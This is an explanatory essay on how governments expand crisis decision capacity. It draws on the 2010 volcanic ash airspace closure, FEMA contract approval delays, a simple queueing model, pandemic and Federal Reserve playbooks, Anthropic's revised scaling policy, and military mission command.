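# How governments expand their capacity to make decisions in a crisis

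## What limits the number of decisions a government can make

Decision bandwidth is the number of consequential decisions an institution can make well in a given time. A government's bandwidth is limited by the small number of people with authority over serious questions, the hours in their day, and the work others must finish before a question is ready for them. In ordinary times this limit rarely matters, because most questions can wait a week. In an emergency, more questions arrive and fewer of them can wait. Two simultaneous emergencies draw on the same few people, which is why *The Amber Book* (2025), the Cabinet Office's crisis manual for UK central government, warns that long use of the central crisis machinery restricts "senior decision-making bandwidth". In 2026, Hodgkin and Durrant of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, described a sense of "permacrisis" in government,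 with conflicts in Ukraine and the Middle East coming within a few years of a pandemic.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, in which case a government that still made decisions at today's pace would face roughly ten years' worth of hard questions every year.

The number of decisions a government can make is separate from its capacity to carry them out. A cabinet can agree in an afternoon to open ten field hospitals but have no nurses to staff them. It can also have rescue crews who are ready to leave but waiting for approval. The two failures look alike from outside because help does not arrive in either case, but they need different remedies, and adding crews does not help when the delay is in approving their deployment.

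Two words in the definition, "consequential" and "well", are hard to apply. "Consequential" excludes routine approvals, but a routine approval can become consequential overnight. "Well" means that a minister who makes twice as many decisions because she has stopped reading her briefing papers has not doubled her bandwidth. There is no agreed unit for counting decisions across a whole government, so in practice the useful measurements cover one kind of decision in one office.

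### The decision cycle

A decision cycle runs from noticing a problem, through analysis, choice and authorisation, to action and feedback. The closure of UK airspace in April 2010 included a fast cycle and a slow one within a single week. The dates come from *A history of ash and aviation*, a timeline by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator.

On Wednesday 14 April the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began to emit heavier plumes of ash. The CAA learned of it that day, advised airlines, and convened a crisis group that met three times a day. Early on Thursday the ash reached Scottish airspace. NATS, the air traffic control body, announced that from midday it would not serve commercial flights in contaminated airspace, and the CAA reinforced this with a formal notice to pilots, about a day after the heavier plumes began.

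The decision was quick because an existing rule had already settled the hard part. International guidance was for aviation authorities to avoid ash "regardless of ash concentration", so they only had to establish whether there was ash in the air, which ground-based lasers and a test aircraft could detect.

The ash covered much of Europe and the weather was settled, so waiting for clean air could have taken weeks. To reopen sooner, authorities had to decide how much ash a jet engine can safely take, which none had yet done. On Friday the CAA set up international conference calls with almost 100 organisations to work on it. On Sunday the engine manufacturers asked for more data before they would agree to any new limit. On Monday European transport ministers agreed to sort airspace into three bands by ash density, but the manufacturers still had no common position on the tolerance level. At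 an emergency meeting at 17:30 on Tuesday, the CAA's board settled on a limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air, with engine and airframe inspections between flights. UK airspace reopened at 22:00, five days and ten hours after it had closed.

Test flights continued to measure the ash, providing feedback for later decisions. When concentrations passed the new limit between 3 and 5 May, airports closed in Scotland and Northern Ireland, while flights continued in the rest of the country.

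*Developing the Resilience to Icelandic Volcanic Eruptions (DRIVE)*, a case study for REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, estimates that the first week's closure across Europe cost airlines about $1.7 billion and the world economy $4.7 billion. An ash threshold set in advance would have saved only some of that, because part of the airspace would probably have exceeded any threshold. Even so, lacking a threshold cost far more than preparing one would have.

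### Where the work queues

Each stage of the cycle has its own people and its own backlog. Events from the same week illustrate several of these stages, and British crisis rules illustrate the others.

The first limit is information. The CAA's *Organisations involved in ash related decisions* describes forecasts that arrive every six hours, so officials who rely on them can base a decision on a new forecast at most four times a day, however fast they work. Information can also be missing because nobody asked for it in time. According to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), a Commons committee found it "simply not good enough" that the government often sought scientific advice only after events had struck. Volcanic ash was one of the committee's examples. The government had received warnings about ash but still dropped it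 from its assessment of major risks in 2009, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

Analysis was the stage that held up the reopening. The CAA describes how airliners without passengers flew behind an aircraft carrying instruments, and how engineers examined the engines before and after each flight for any link between ash density and damage. Ministers could not have hurried this much. The Secretary of State for Transport had been in regular contact with the CAA since Friday, and a quicker minister would only have waited longer for the engine makers. (The CAA is describing its own performance here, and one would expect a flattering account. The dates at least fit its version.)

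In a wider crisis, ministers' time becomes scarce because questions come from many departments and only a handful of people can settle disputes between them. In Britain, senior officials normally meet before ministers do to identify what ministers need to consider, which helps protect ministers' time.

The need for legal authority can delay a decision that everybody already agrees on. NATS could simply announce that it would withhold its service, but making emergency regulations under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act takes more steps. There must be an emergency, the need must be urgent, and the provisions must be necessary, appropriate and proportionate. The lead department then drafts the regulations, the whole government has to agree to them, and the devolved governments must be consulted unless urgency prevents it. No government had used these powers when the Cabinet Office revised its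 manual in April 2025, so nobody knows how long the process takes in practice.

Spending decisions can also require approval from outside the department. Much crisis spending falls into the Treasury's category of "novel, contentious or repercussive", so departments need the Treasury's agreement before committing any money. If a department's accounting officer, the official who answers for its spending, cannot meet the usual standards, the officer has to ask a minister for a formal direction. These requests add to the decisions waiting for ministers' time.

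Work can also pile up at the last stage, when decisions are carried out. In 2010, inspection crews, controllers and aerodromes had to adopt the new requirements within hours, and they seem to have done so smoothly.

### Finding the stage that limits the rest

At any given time, one stage usually limits the speed of the whole cycle, and speeding up the others achieves little. To find it, an official can take one type of decision and record the dates on which each item reached and left each desk. The limiting stage is normally the one where items arrive faster than they leave or spend most of their time waiting. The official first needs a list of who may decide what, and *Policy making in a crisis* (2026), the Institute for Government's guide for civil servants, therefore includes the question of whether staff know "what should be escalated, when and to whom".

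A government makes a decision by default when a deadline passes, a contract lapses or an option expires while the question is still waiting for an answer. A log of decisions shows backlogs and waiting times but not default decisions, so someone has to look for those separately.

On 11 June 2025 Kristi Noem, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered that every contract or grant above $100,000 in her department have her personal approval. The department includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays for disaster relief. Whistleblowers gave FEMA's internal log of approval requests to staff who work for the Democrats on the Senate's homeland security committee. The log listed 1,062 requests up to 8 September 2025. Noem had approved about 13% of them, and those approvals had taken three weeks on average.

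Over some 90 days, 1,062 requests came in, or about 12 a day. Only 13% of them, about 138, got through, which is between one and two a day. If the log is anywhere near complete, the queue would never have cleared at that rate. The three-week average wait is also too low because it covers only the requests that got through, and the staff themselves note that the real wait may have been longer. A better measure would include how long the remaining requests had been waiting.

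A delayed approval became a decision by default during the Texas floods of 4 July 2025, which killed 138 people. FEMA had sent a call-centre contract up for approval on 3 July, and the Secretary approved it on 10 July. Between 6 and 10 July, according to press reports that the staff cite, FEMA answered about 15,000 of 55,000 calls from survivors. In a memo of 10 July, reported in NPR's *Federal records contradict what FEMA leader told Congress about Texas flood* (2025), FEMA acknowledged that most calls were going unanswered and that the contract had been on hold since 5 July. To callers this looked like a failure of execution, a shortage of telephone staff, but it was caused by the wait for approval. The funding also ran for only 30 days at a time, so the same contract could need a new decision every month.

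People also work around a bottleneck, and their workarounds are further evidence of it. The Senate staff cite reports of a jump in DHS contracts worth $99,999, and one agency signed a contract for $99,999.99.

DHS rejected these findings. The Fiscal Times' *Noem's Spending Reviews Have Delayed Disaster Aid* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who denied any "systemic delays" and said there was no evidence for the three-week average. The department had earlier claimed that the reviews saved about $50 million a day. The Senate staff work for the Secretary's political opponents, and there is no comparable log from before the order, so theirs cannot show how much slower approvals became. Still, there seems to be good evidence that a long queue existed. Axios' *The contracting mess Noem's leaving behind at DHS* (2026) cites a source familiar with the department who described a "mountain" of contracts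 and invoices on her desk in March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process, giving hope to FEMA relief* (2026) reports that her successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded the rule on 1 April. By then, immigration enforcement staff had heard that only their contracts of $25 million or more, 250 times the $100,000 threshold, would need approval at the top, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

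### A simple queueing model

Why does a desk that copes on Monday drown by Friday? The simplest model in queueing theory gives most of the answer. Suppose one decision-maker can handle m decisions a day on average, and a new ones arrive per day. Arrivals come at random, some decisions take longer than others (also at random), and the decision-maker takes them in order. If a is smaller than m, the mean time a decision spends in the system, waiting and handling together, is

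mean time = 1 / (m − a).

Take a minister who can handle ten decisions a day, so m = 10.

| Arrivals per day (a) | Share of capacity in use | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

Each decision needs only a tenth of a day of the minister's attention, so at 9.5 arrivals a day, 1.9 of the 2 days are spent waiting. Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.9 adds less than a quarter to the load but makes the delay twenty times as long, because the minister can't save unused time from quiet periods for busy ones. When several hard questions arrive together, only spare capacity can clear them, and at 99% load there is hardly any. Above ten arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows without limit. At 12 a day it grows by two decisions a day, reaching about 60 after a month.

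Because of the same curve, reducing the load on a minister who is near her limit greatly shortens delays. Suppose the minister at 9.5 arrivals a day lets officials settle 30% of them without asking her. She then receives 6.65 a day, and the mean time to a decision falls from 2 days to 1/(10 − 6.65), or about 0.3 days. To get the same result by working faster, she would have to handle nearly 13 decisions a day instead of 10.

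Delegation works only if the official who receives the decisions has spare capacity. The minister gave away 2.85 decisions a day. An official who can handle four a day will decide each one in about 0.9 days on average. One who can handle only three a day will take 6.7 days, which is worse than leaving the decisions with the minister.

This model is crude, and its exact numbers are not very reliable. It doesn't account for priorities, whereas real offices take urgent items first, which makes the others wait longer. Where nobody has set the order openly, people with access to the decision-maker may get their items handled sooner. The Senate staff cite a ProPublica report that Noem sped up more than $11 million for a historic pier in Florida after a major donor contacted her.

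The model also treats decisions as independent. In 2010 the ash limit, the airspace bands and the inspection rules had to be consistent, and three officials setting them separately might have chosen rules that conflicted. The 30% that a minister delegates has to be separable from the rest, so the gain in the example is probably near the upper end of what delegation achieves.

The formula describes a long-run average with steady arrival rates, but decisions in a crisis come in waves. If 15 decisions a day reach our minister, who can make 10, she will have a backlog of about 50 after ten days. If arrivals then drop to 9 a day, the backlog will shrink by only one a day and take about fifty days to clear. An office can therefore stay overloaded long after an emergency ends, and a second emergency within those fifty days would add to the remaining backlog.

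The model's most important omission may be the quality of decisions. It takes m as fixed, but a tired or hurried minister can raise it by thinking less about each decision. The Institute for Government therefore advises civil servants to settle which checks they must keep even at speed, even if only a quick assessment of impact or fraud risk. DHS defended its spending rule mainly on grounds of quality, arguing that slow review at the top catches waste. The log of waiting times records only the delay from that review, so it can't be used to refute the argument.

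### Five ways to gain capacity

Governments have found five broad ways to raise the limit, and they act on different parts of the model.

Governments can do some of the analysis before a crisis by agreeing on rules, plans or thresholds, so that each decision takes less work when it comes. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, the three-band system was ready, airlines could fly in denser ash if they had made a safety case, and the disruption lasted a few days. The CAA credits better preparation, but the two eruptions differed in more than the rules in place.

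Governments can let lower-level officials make more decisions, so fewer reach the top, as in the 30% example. The new DHS threshold did this cheaply because it required no new staff.

Governments can reorganise decision-making at the top by involving fewer people, freeing leaders from other duties, or giving a separate body its own authority over one problem. A separate body can make decisions in parallel with the existing leadership, which helps to the extent that the two do not repeatedly make conflicting decisions.

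Governments can hire more analysts and drafters, which helps when questions are waiting to be prepared, or more staff to carry out decisions, which helps when those are waiting. Extra people help much less when everything is waiting for one person's signature, and newcomers take up the time of those who must brief them.

Governments can also add machines, today mainly AI systems that gather information, summarise it and draft options. These speed up the early stages of the cycle. But if the limiting stage is a minister's attention, faster preparation only means that more finished papers reach the minister each day. If the minister is busy 95% of the time, every paper waits longer in the model.

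## Preparing decisions before the crisis

UK airspace stayed closed for five days in April 2010 largely because nobody had decided beforehand how much ash a jet engine can safely take. A government can avoid some such delays by writing a playbook, a plan that sets out the decisions, options and responsibilities for a foreseen type of crisis. Writing one takes officials' time in quiet years, and the crisis may never come or may not fit the plan.

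### How to prepare a decision

The US National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for coordinating security policy, drew up one such plan after the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Its *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* (2016) gives a table of questions for each stage of an outbreak, with the agencies that can answer them, and then lists the decisions for that stage and the body responsible for each. The same layout would suit most other crises. The procedure has seven steps.

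1. List the decisions the scenario will force. Walk through it day by day and write down each question that someone would have to settle, with the options.
2. Set a trigger for each decision, meaning a condition that starts the prepared response. It should be something an official can observe. In the NSC's tables, one sign of a "credible threat" is a case reaching the United States, whether or not the disease is spreading there. That is easier to check than "high mortality", which early data may not settle.
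3. Name who decides, and a deputy. The person needs real power over the question. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) gives the example of the health department, which was responsible for pandemic preparedness but could not settle a dispute with the Home Office over health checks at the border.
4. Draft the order and find its legal basis. If the law is doubtful, this is the time to change it. The UK Government (2026), in its response to the Inquiry's second report, agreed to review whether its emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act would work in a pandemic.
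5. Arrange the money, either as a reserve or as a draft request to the legislature. Amy Pope, who worked on the NSC staff, listed contingency funding among the things the Ebola response had needed, according to notes of a talk published by the One Health Commission.
6. Rehearse with the people who would hold the posts. Britain's Exercise Pegasus, in September and October 2025, tested parts of a pandemic task force and was the country's largest pandemic exercise so far.
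7. Set a review date and name an owner. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, wants a new pandemic strategy and a national exercise to test it at least every three years, as reported in The National's *UK prepared for the wrong pandemic* (2024).

Plans differ in how much they leave to be decided during the crisis. With a checklist, an official knows what to ask and whom to consult, but someone still has to make every decision. A trigger requires a named person to make a decision when a set condition is met, as the thresholds for activating COBR do. Pre-authorisation goes further and lets an official act as soon as the condition is met, without further approval from superiors, within the legal limits on delegation.

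In the queueing model, if a minister receives 9.5 decisions a day and can handle ten, each decision takes two days on average. If checklists cut her work per decision by a tenth, she can handle 11.1 a day and the mean time falls to about 0.6 days. If pre-authorisation instead removes a tenth of the decisions from her workload, it falls to about 0.7 days. A trigger does not change the mean time, but it starts the process sooner, which matters when the delay comes from nobody having raised the question.

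Pre-authorisation is the fastest of these, but it can produce actions that nobody would have chosen. The 2010 rule against flying through any ash, which worked much like a pre-authorisation, quickly closed British airspace, including parts that engineers later judged safe. Pre-authorisation seems best reserved for actions that are easy to reverse, or for cases where a delay would do much more harm than a false alarm.

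### How much time the Federal Reserve saved

The US Federal Reserve created emergency lending facilities in 2008 and relaunched some of them in March 2020, which provides an unusually direct test of preparing decisions before a crisis. One of these, the Commercial Paper Funding Facility, bought commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies sell to cover costs such as payroll.

Analysis Group's *Learning from Lehman* dates the start of the acute phase of the 2008 crisis to 16 September, when shares in the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that investors had treated as almost equivalent to cash, fell below a dollar. The Federal Reserve announced its commercial paper facility 21 days later and opened it 20 days after that, according to the dates in the New Bagehot Project's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility (US)*.

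| Facility | Announced | Began operating |
|---|---|---|
| Money market fund facility, 2008 | 19 September 2008 | 22 September 2008 |
| Commercial paper facility, 2008 | 7 October 2008 | 27 October 2008 |
| Commercial paper facility, 2020 | 17 March 2020 | 14 April 2020 |

The Federal Reserve announced its commercial paper facility much sooner after trouble began in 2020 than in 2008. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Announces Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2020), a law firm's note published that day, describes a market under strain "in recent days", whereas the 2008 facility followed several weeks of severe volatility. If the 2020 strain had lasted about a week, having an existing design saved roughly two weeks. This is only a rough estimate because there is no agreed date for when the strain began.

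The relaunched facility then took 28 days to open, eight more than the original. The design and the legal basis, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, already existed, but officials still had to settle new terms and set up its operations again. According to the New York Fed, $10 billion of Treasury equity backed the 2020 version. WilmerHale gives the initially announced price as 200 basis points (two percentage points) over a benchmark rate, compared with 100 in 2008. The earlier work therefore saved time mostly before the announcement. Announcing sooner was still useful, because a promise to buy can calm lenders before any purchase takes place. Conditions improved in the following weeks, although the Federal Reserve took many other steps that month.

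The money market fund facility in the top row of the table was also new in 2008, yet it was operating six days after the Reserve Primary Fund broke the buck. A central bank under enough pressure can create a facility quickly without preparing it in advance, at least when the task is narrow.

An arrangement already in place saves more time than a plan that still has to be set up. On 15 March 2020 the Federal Reserve and five other central banks cut the price of borrowing dollars through their existing swap lines by a quarter of a percentage point. The Federal Reserve uses these lines to supply dollars abroad. The American Action Forum's *The Federal Reserve Responds to the Threat of Coronavirus* dates the cut two days before the commercial paper announcement. Because the lines were already open, the banks only had to agree on new terms.

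### A plan that officials did not follow closely

The National Security Council's 2016 playbook suited the COVID-19 crisis. The council had put novel coronaviruses on its list of dangerous pathogens. The playbook's "credible threat" stage, which includes any imported case, would have begun by January 2020, when doctors confirmed the first American infection. For that stage, the playbook recommended early budget analysis and an early decision on whether to ask Congress for more money.

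Officials disagree about how well the Trump administration used the plans. In ABC News' *'They didn't run the plays'*, Ron Klain, who had coordinated the Obama White House's response to Ebola, blamed the administration for ignoring the plan. A senior administration official replied that staff had consulted the playbooks and used ideas from them, but gave no example when ABC asked for one. Elizabeth Neumann, an assistant secretary of homeland security until April 2020, thought the administration had done many of the things in the plans, but too slowly.

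Her account is the most plausible of the three, given how the playbook worked. It was mainly a checklist, its authors described it as a guide, and it didn't require anyone to act by a certain date. Its stages had triggers, but these led to meetings of committees that the White House had to convene.

The playbook also had to survive a change of president. Critics argue that the NSC made this harder by closing its pandemic office, while officials told ABC that another office had absorbed the work without cutting any pandemic posts. A former head of the NSC's biodefence directorate makes a similar case to the officials' in the Hudson Institute's *No, the White House didn't dissolve its pandemic response office* (2020). Either way, most of the people who would have to use the playbook had not written it. New office-holders need to rehearse a plan soon after they arrive, or they may not think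 of it in the first week of a crisis.

There is little evidence for Klain's claim to ABC that following the playbook would have made a big difference. Julie Gerberding, who ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until 2009, credits earlier planning for the response to that year's swine flu, which killed fewer than 13,000 Americans. But the virus had a fatality rate of only 0.01% to 0.04%, according to the NSC, so the low death toll is weak evidence that the plans were good.

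### A plan for the wrong event

British officials had to drop most of the plan they had expected to use. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024), Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The only UK-wide pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Three successive health secretaries were responsible for it, and none updated it. Officials believed it could be adapted to other respiratory diseases, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". *Federal Pandemic Response Plans* (Meyer, 2022) found that the vast majority of US federal pandemic plans also dealt only with influenza.

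The choice of virus was probably not the worst mistake. The planners assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through the country, so they planned to cope with the results. In their bad case, half the population would have symptoms and 2.5% of those people would die. With 67 million people, that is

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The UK's pandemic strategy had no section on suppression, which means cutting infections enough to reverse an epidemic's growth. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that leaving it out was a much bigger error than planning for flu. He had an interest in blaming a document he had inherited, though he had been responsible for it since July 2018. But the Inquiry's own list of flaws begins with the failure to consider prevention.

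Testing, contact tracing and isolation were missing from pandemic planning, but they were routine in a separate NHS England programme for rare and dangerous infections. Nobody had connected that programme to pandemic planning or prepared to expand it. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a pandemic response. George Osborne, a former chancellor, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a population staying at home for months.

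Witnesses drew different lessons. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official, said his department had relied too much on plans and now thinks more about flexible capabilities. A Second Permanent Secretary to the Treasury argued that detailed plans for every contingency would be impossible with the staff available. The Inquiry wants a broader strategy that covers diseases killing anywhere from 0.01% to more than 10% of those infected and sets out the likely effects and side effects of each possible response.

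These positions conflict less than they seem to. Laboratories and contact tracers are useful against many diseases, so it makes sense to invest in them without planning for one particular scenario. But governments also have to prepare decisions, such as who may close schools, on what evidence and under which law. A few of these decisions recur across most pandemics.

### Weighing a plan that may not fit

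Suppose a plan lets a government act 14 days sooner if the crisis matches it, about the saving estimated for the Federal Reserve's announcement. If the crisis does not match, officials follow the plan anyway and act 21 days later than they would have with no plan at all. Let p be the probability of a match. If every day of delay does equal harm, the plan helps on average when

14p > 21(1 − p), or p > 60%.

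In an epidemic that doubles every week, delay adds much more harm than acting early prevents. Acting 14 days sooner cuts infections to a quarter, which prevents 75% of the harm expected without a plan. Acting 21 days later multiplies infections by eight, which adds seven times the harm expected without a plan. The match probability must now exceed 7/(7 + 0.75), or about 90%, for the plan to reduce expected harm.

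A rule could require an official to compare the plan's written assumptions with the facts in the first few days of a crisis. In a hypothetical case, this check would delay the response by one day when the plan fits and limit the delay to five days when it does not.

| | Equal harm each day | Harm doubles every week |
|---|---|---|
| No early check | 60% | 90% |
| Early check | 28% | 47% |

The figures in the table are the lowest match probabilities at which the plan is worth following. They leave out the work of writing it, and they count a mismatched plan as useless, although parts of it usually still apply. The 21-day figure is invented. Still, the early check makes a large difference in both columns, and it needs only a list of assumptions and a named person to test them.

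A plan that nobody uses would have a different effect in this model. It saves no time and causes no delay, so the government loses only the cost of preparing it. (It may do further harm if its existence makes leaders feel safe. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, England's deputy chief medical officer called the country an "international exemplar" of preparedness early in the pandemic.)

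### Whether commitments hold under pressure

A plan can fit the event and still fail if the people who made it change their minds when they see the consequences of following it. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy included a strong presumption in favour of voluntary compliance, but on 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home. Few would argue that the government should have kept to the presumption just because it was written down.

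The AI company Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

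Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so other developers were unlikely to face similar requirements. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

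*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

Critics of Anthropic's policy change argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a published report admitting high risk will attract less attention. Other companies may weaken their own policies without adding the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Some people have lost trust in the company because they thought the pledge was binding, although a footnote had always allowed exceptions and the second version had widened them to cover cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. The critics also say that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic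 should press harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund nonetheless think it better to drop a commitment openly than to keep one that the company would not honour. That judgement is reasonable for February 2026, but it also means that outsiders could not rely on the pledge before then. The company revised the policy before an actual pause could test it.

The parts that held were the less burdensome ones. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and has kept them. A government that wants a prepared commitment to survive should therefore ask who will bear the burden when the commitment takes effect and whether rivals will bear it too. It should also make sure that someone other than the party bound by the commitment can enforce it. A law or treaty does this better than a policy its author can rewrite, but it will also be harder to change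 if the plan turns out to be wrong.

### Playbooks for AI incidents

Public documents only partly show which governments have playbooks for serious AI incidents, because such plans are often confidential. The NSC's pandemic playbook, for example, was marked "Not for public distribution" and became public only because Politico released it.

The clearest published arrangements are the UK's, which cover crises in general. According to the UK Government, officials have drafted a "Concept of Operations" for each catastrophic risk, setting out which bodies would meet and how they would make decisions. In a pandemic, COBR would manage the first phase, and a Cabinet Office task force might then take over, with one committee of ministers for strategy and another for operations. The government's account does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether there is a separate plan for a serious AI incident.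 The general arrangements would apply either way, but they mostly specify who would meet rather than what those people should order.

Other governments have put the duty to prepare on companies. California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These frameworks may improve a company's own decisions, but they do not set out when a minister should intervene. Anthropic aims to publish a "regulatory ladder" of proposed government policies that become stricter as risk rises. This would be closer to a playbook for governments.

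A government writing its own playbook would have to decide who may order a company to shut down a model, under which law, and who in the company must be reachable at night. It would also have to define what triggers the playbook, which Anthropic's experience with ambiguous thresholds suggests may be difficult. Officials can establish fairly quickly that an AI system has broken into a hospital's network, but proving that a model can help someone build a biological weapon may take longer than the crisis allows. A playbook that requires that proof could take effect too late.

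## Delegating decisions through mission command

A playbook covers only the situations its writers foresaw. When the facts turn out differently, someone has to depart from the plan, and if only a minister may do so, every departure has to wait for her. She can reduce the backlog by delegating, which means letting a lower level decide, within stated limits, without asking first. Armies have long experience of delegating under pressure, using a method called mission command. Superiors state the purpose and the result they want, and subordinates choose how to achieve it.

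Armies need mission command because commanders, too, can't make every decision themselves. According to the US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019), no single person can "keep up with the number of decisions that need to be made during combat".

### From Prussia to the US Army

Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) quotes a description of Jena in which Marshal Ney pushed his troops into the French line without orders, while Prussian infantry stopped to form up within range of French skirmishers. The officers who then rebuilt the Prussian army, led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, wanted subordinates who could act independently. By 1837, Prussian regulations required officers to act on the intention behind an order when they could not carry out the order itself,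 according to *Understanding mission command* (Sharpe and Creviston, 2015).

Accounts differ on how directly mission command came out of these reforms. The US Army's manual, which misdates Jena to 1809, presents it as a result of them. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an Australian Army journal article, traces it instead to 16 December 1858, when the Prussian regent ordered his generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors". The army did not fully commit to the method until its field manual of 1888, 30 years later.

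Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, was the method's most famous advocate. In his instructions of 1869, quoted in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018), he advised commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary and to keep orders shorter and more general the higher their rank. Moltke also thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work, until he has more tasks than he can complete.

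His opponents, the "normal-tacticians", wanted uniform procedures because they feared that an attack would lose its mass and firepower if every junior officer improvised. They lost the argument in 1888, but a related worry about discipline proved justified. By the Second World War, senior German officers were pursuing their own plans on the pretext that they had orders "to destroy the enemy". Almost any plan can serve a purpose that broad, so a superior who delegates also has to set limits.

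The U.S. Army had a similar idea by 1905, when its regulations advised officers to stress the object of an order and leave the means open. The Army set out six principles of mission command in 2012 and revised them in 2019. According to *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019), the Army had been using the term for a philosophy, a set of staff functions and the supporting computer systems, which confused people.

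Soldiers had also noticed that the Army did not always practise what it taught. In the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, who ran its training and doctrine command, conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". New manuals had not solved the problem, although Alexander (2020), in *Mission Command*, counted five rewrites of one of the relevant field manuals since 2003. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reports that officers studying at the college blamed overly bureaucratic processes at home bases, among other trends. An officer who needs permission for routine matters in peacetime gets little practice at deciding alone, and the same is probably true of civil servants.

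### The seven principles

The table gives the principles in the 2019 manual, with a suggested equivalent for a ministry.

| Principle | Meaning in the manual | Equivalent in a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Commanders and subordinates can do their tasks to standard | The official has handled or rehearsed similar cases |
| Mutual trust | Each side has confidence that the other is reliable and able | The minister knows the official's judgement, and the official expects her support |
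| Shared understanding | Both have a common view of the situation and the purpose | Both work from the same situation report |
| Commander's intent | A short statement of the purpose and desired end state | The minister writes one paragraph on the result she wants |
| Mission orders | Orders that set results and leave the method open | Instructions cover tasks, money, deadlines and limits |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act within the intent | The official changes the plan and reports the change |
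| Risk acceptance | Leaders take considered risks and do not wait for certainty | The minister settles in advance which errors she will tolerate |

Trust is probably the hardest of these to build quickly. The Army believes it grows through shared experience, with few shortcuts. Sharpe and Creviston cite research finding that people trust leaders who work close to them more than distant ones, which is a problem for a minister whose crisis staff have just arrived from other departments. According to the manual, newly formed units start with a basic level of trust because their members have had the same training and use the same terms. A civil service could get some of this benefit by training crisis staff together in advance. A minister can also begin by delegating small decisions that are easy to reverse, then give officials more authority as she sees how they use it.

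The commander's intent may have three parts. The purpose explains why the operation matters to the wider effort. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, whichever unit does it. The end state is the set of conditions that should exist when the operation ends. The intent should be short enough for people two levels down to remember, and anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Commanders are supposed to write it themselves and, where possible, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask questions. Field Marshal Slim, whom the manual quotes, let his staff write all his operation orders in the Second World War except the paragraph on his intention.

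### One order written twice

Suppose a river may flood a housing estate tonight, and a regional director wants an official to move the residents. He could give her detailed instructions:

> At 16:00, send six buses along the river road to the Riverside estate. Collect residents from the car park and take them to the sports hall on Mill Lane. Open the hall at 17:00 with 200 beds from the county store.

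Or he could give her his intent, with limits:

> The river may flood the Riverside estate tonight, and I want nobody there to be in danger when it does. Warn every household, move those who want to leave, and house them somewhere warm. By 21:00 they should all be in shelter, and we should have a list of anyone who stayed. You may spend up to £50,000 and use any public building except the hospital. Do not force anyone to leave. Keep the hill road clear for ambulances after 18:00. Report at 19:00, and call me before you go beyond these limits.

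At 15:30 the river road floods. Under the detailed instructions, the official has to ask for a new route, but the director is in a meeting until 17:30. A bold official might send the buses over the hill without asking. But the instructions gave her a route and no reasons, so she does not know about the ambulances and might block them.

With the second order, she can send the buses over the hill at once and have them off the road by 18:00. If that route makes the sports hall too far away, she can open a school nearby. At 19:00, she tells the director what she has done.

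At 19:30 a new forecast puts the flood a metre higher, and some residents still refuse to leave. She does not have the authority to force them out, so she calls the director. He is more likely to answer because he has had fewer calls that evening than he would have had if he had given everyone detailed instructions.

Sonnenberger describes a German army rule for subordinates who cannot reach their superior. They may depart from the mission if the conditions behind it no longer exist and the matter cannot wait. The test is whether the superior would have given the same mission had he known how things would develop. Subordinates must still follow the superior's intent and report the change as soon as possible. A ministry could write the same rule into its orders, though it could not give officials legal powers they lack.

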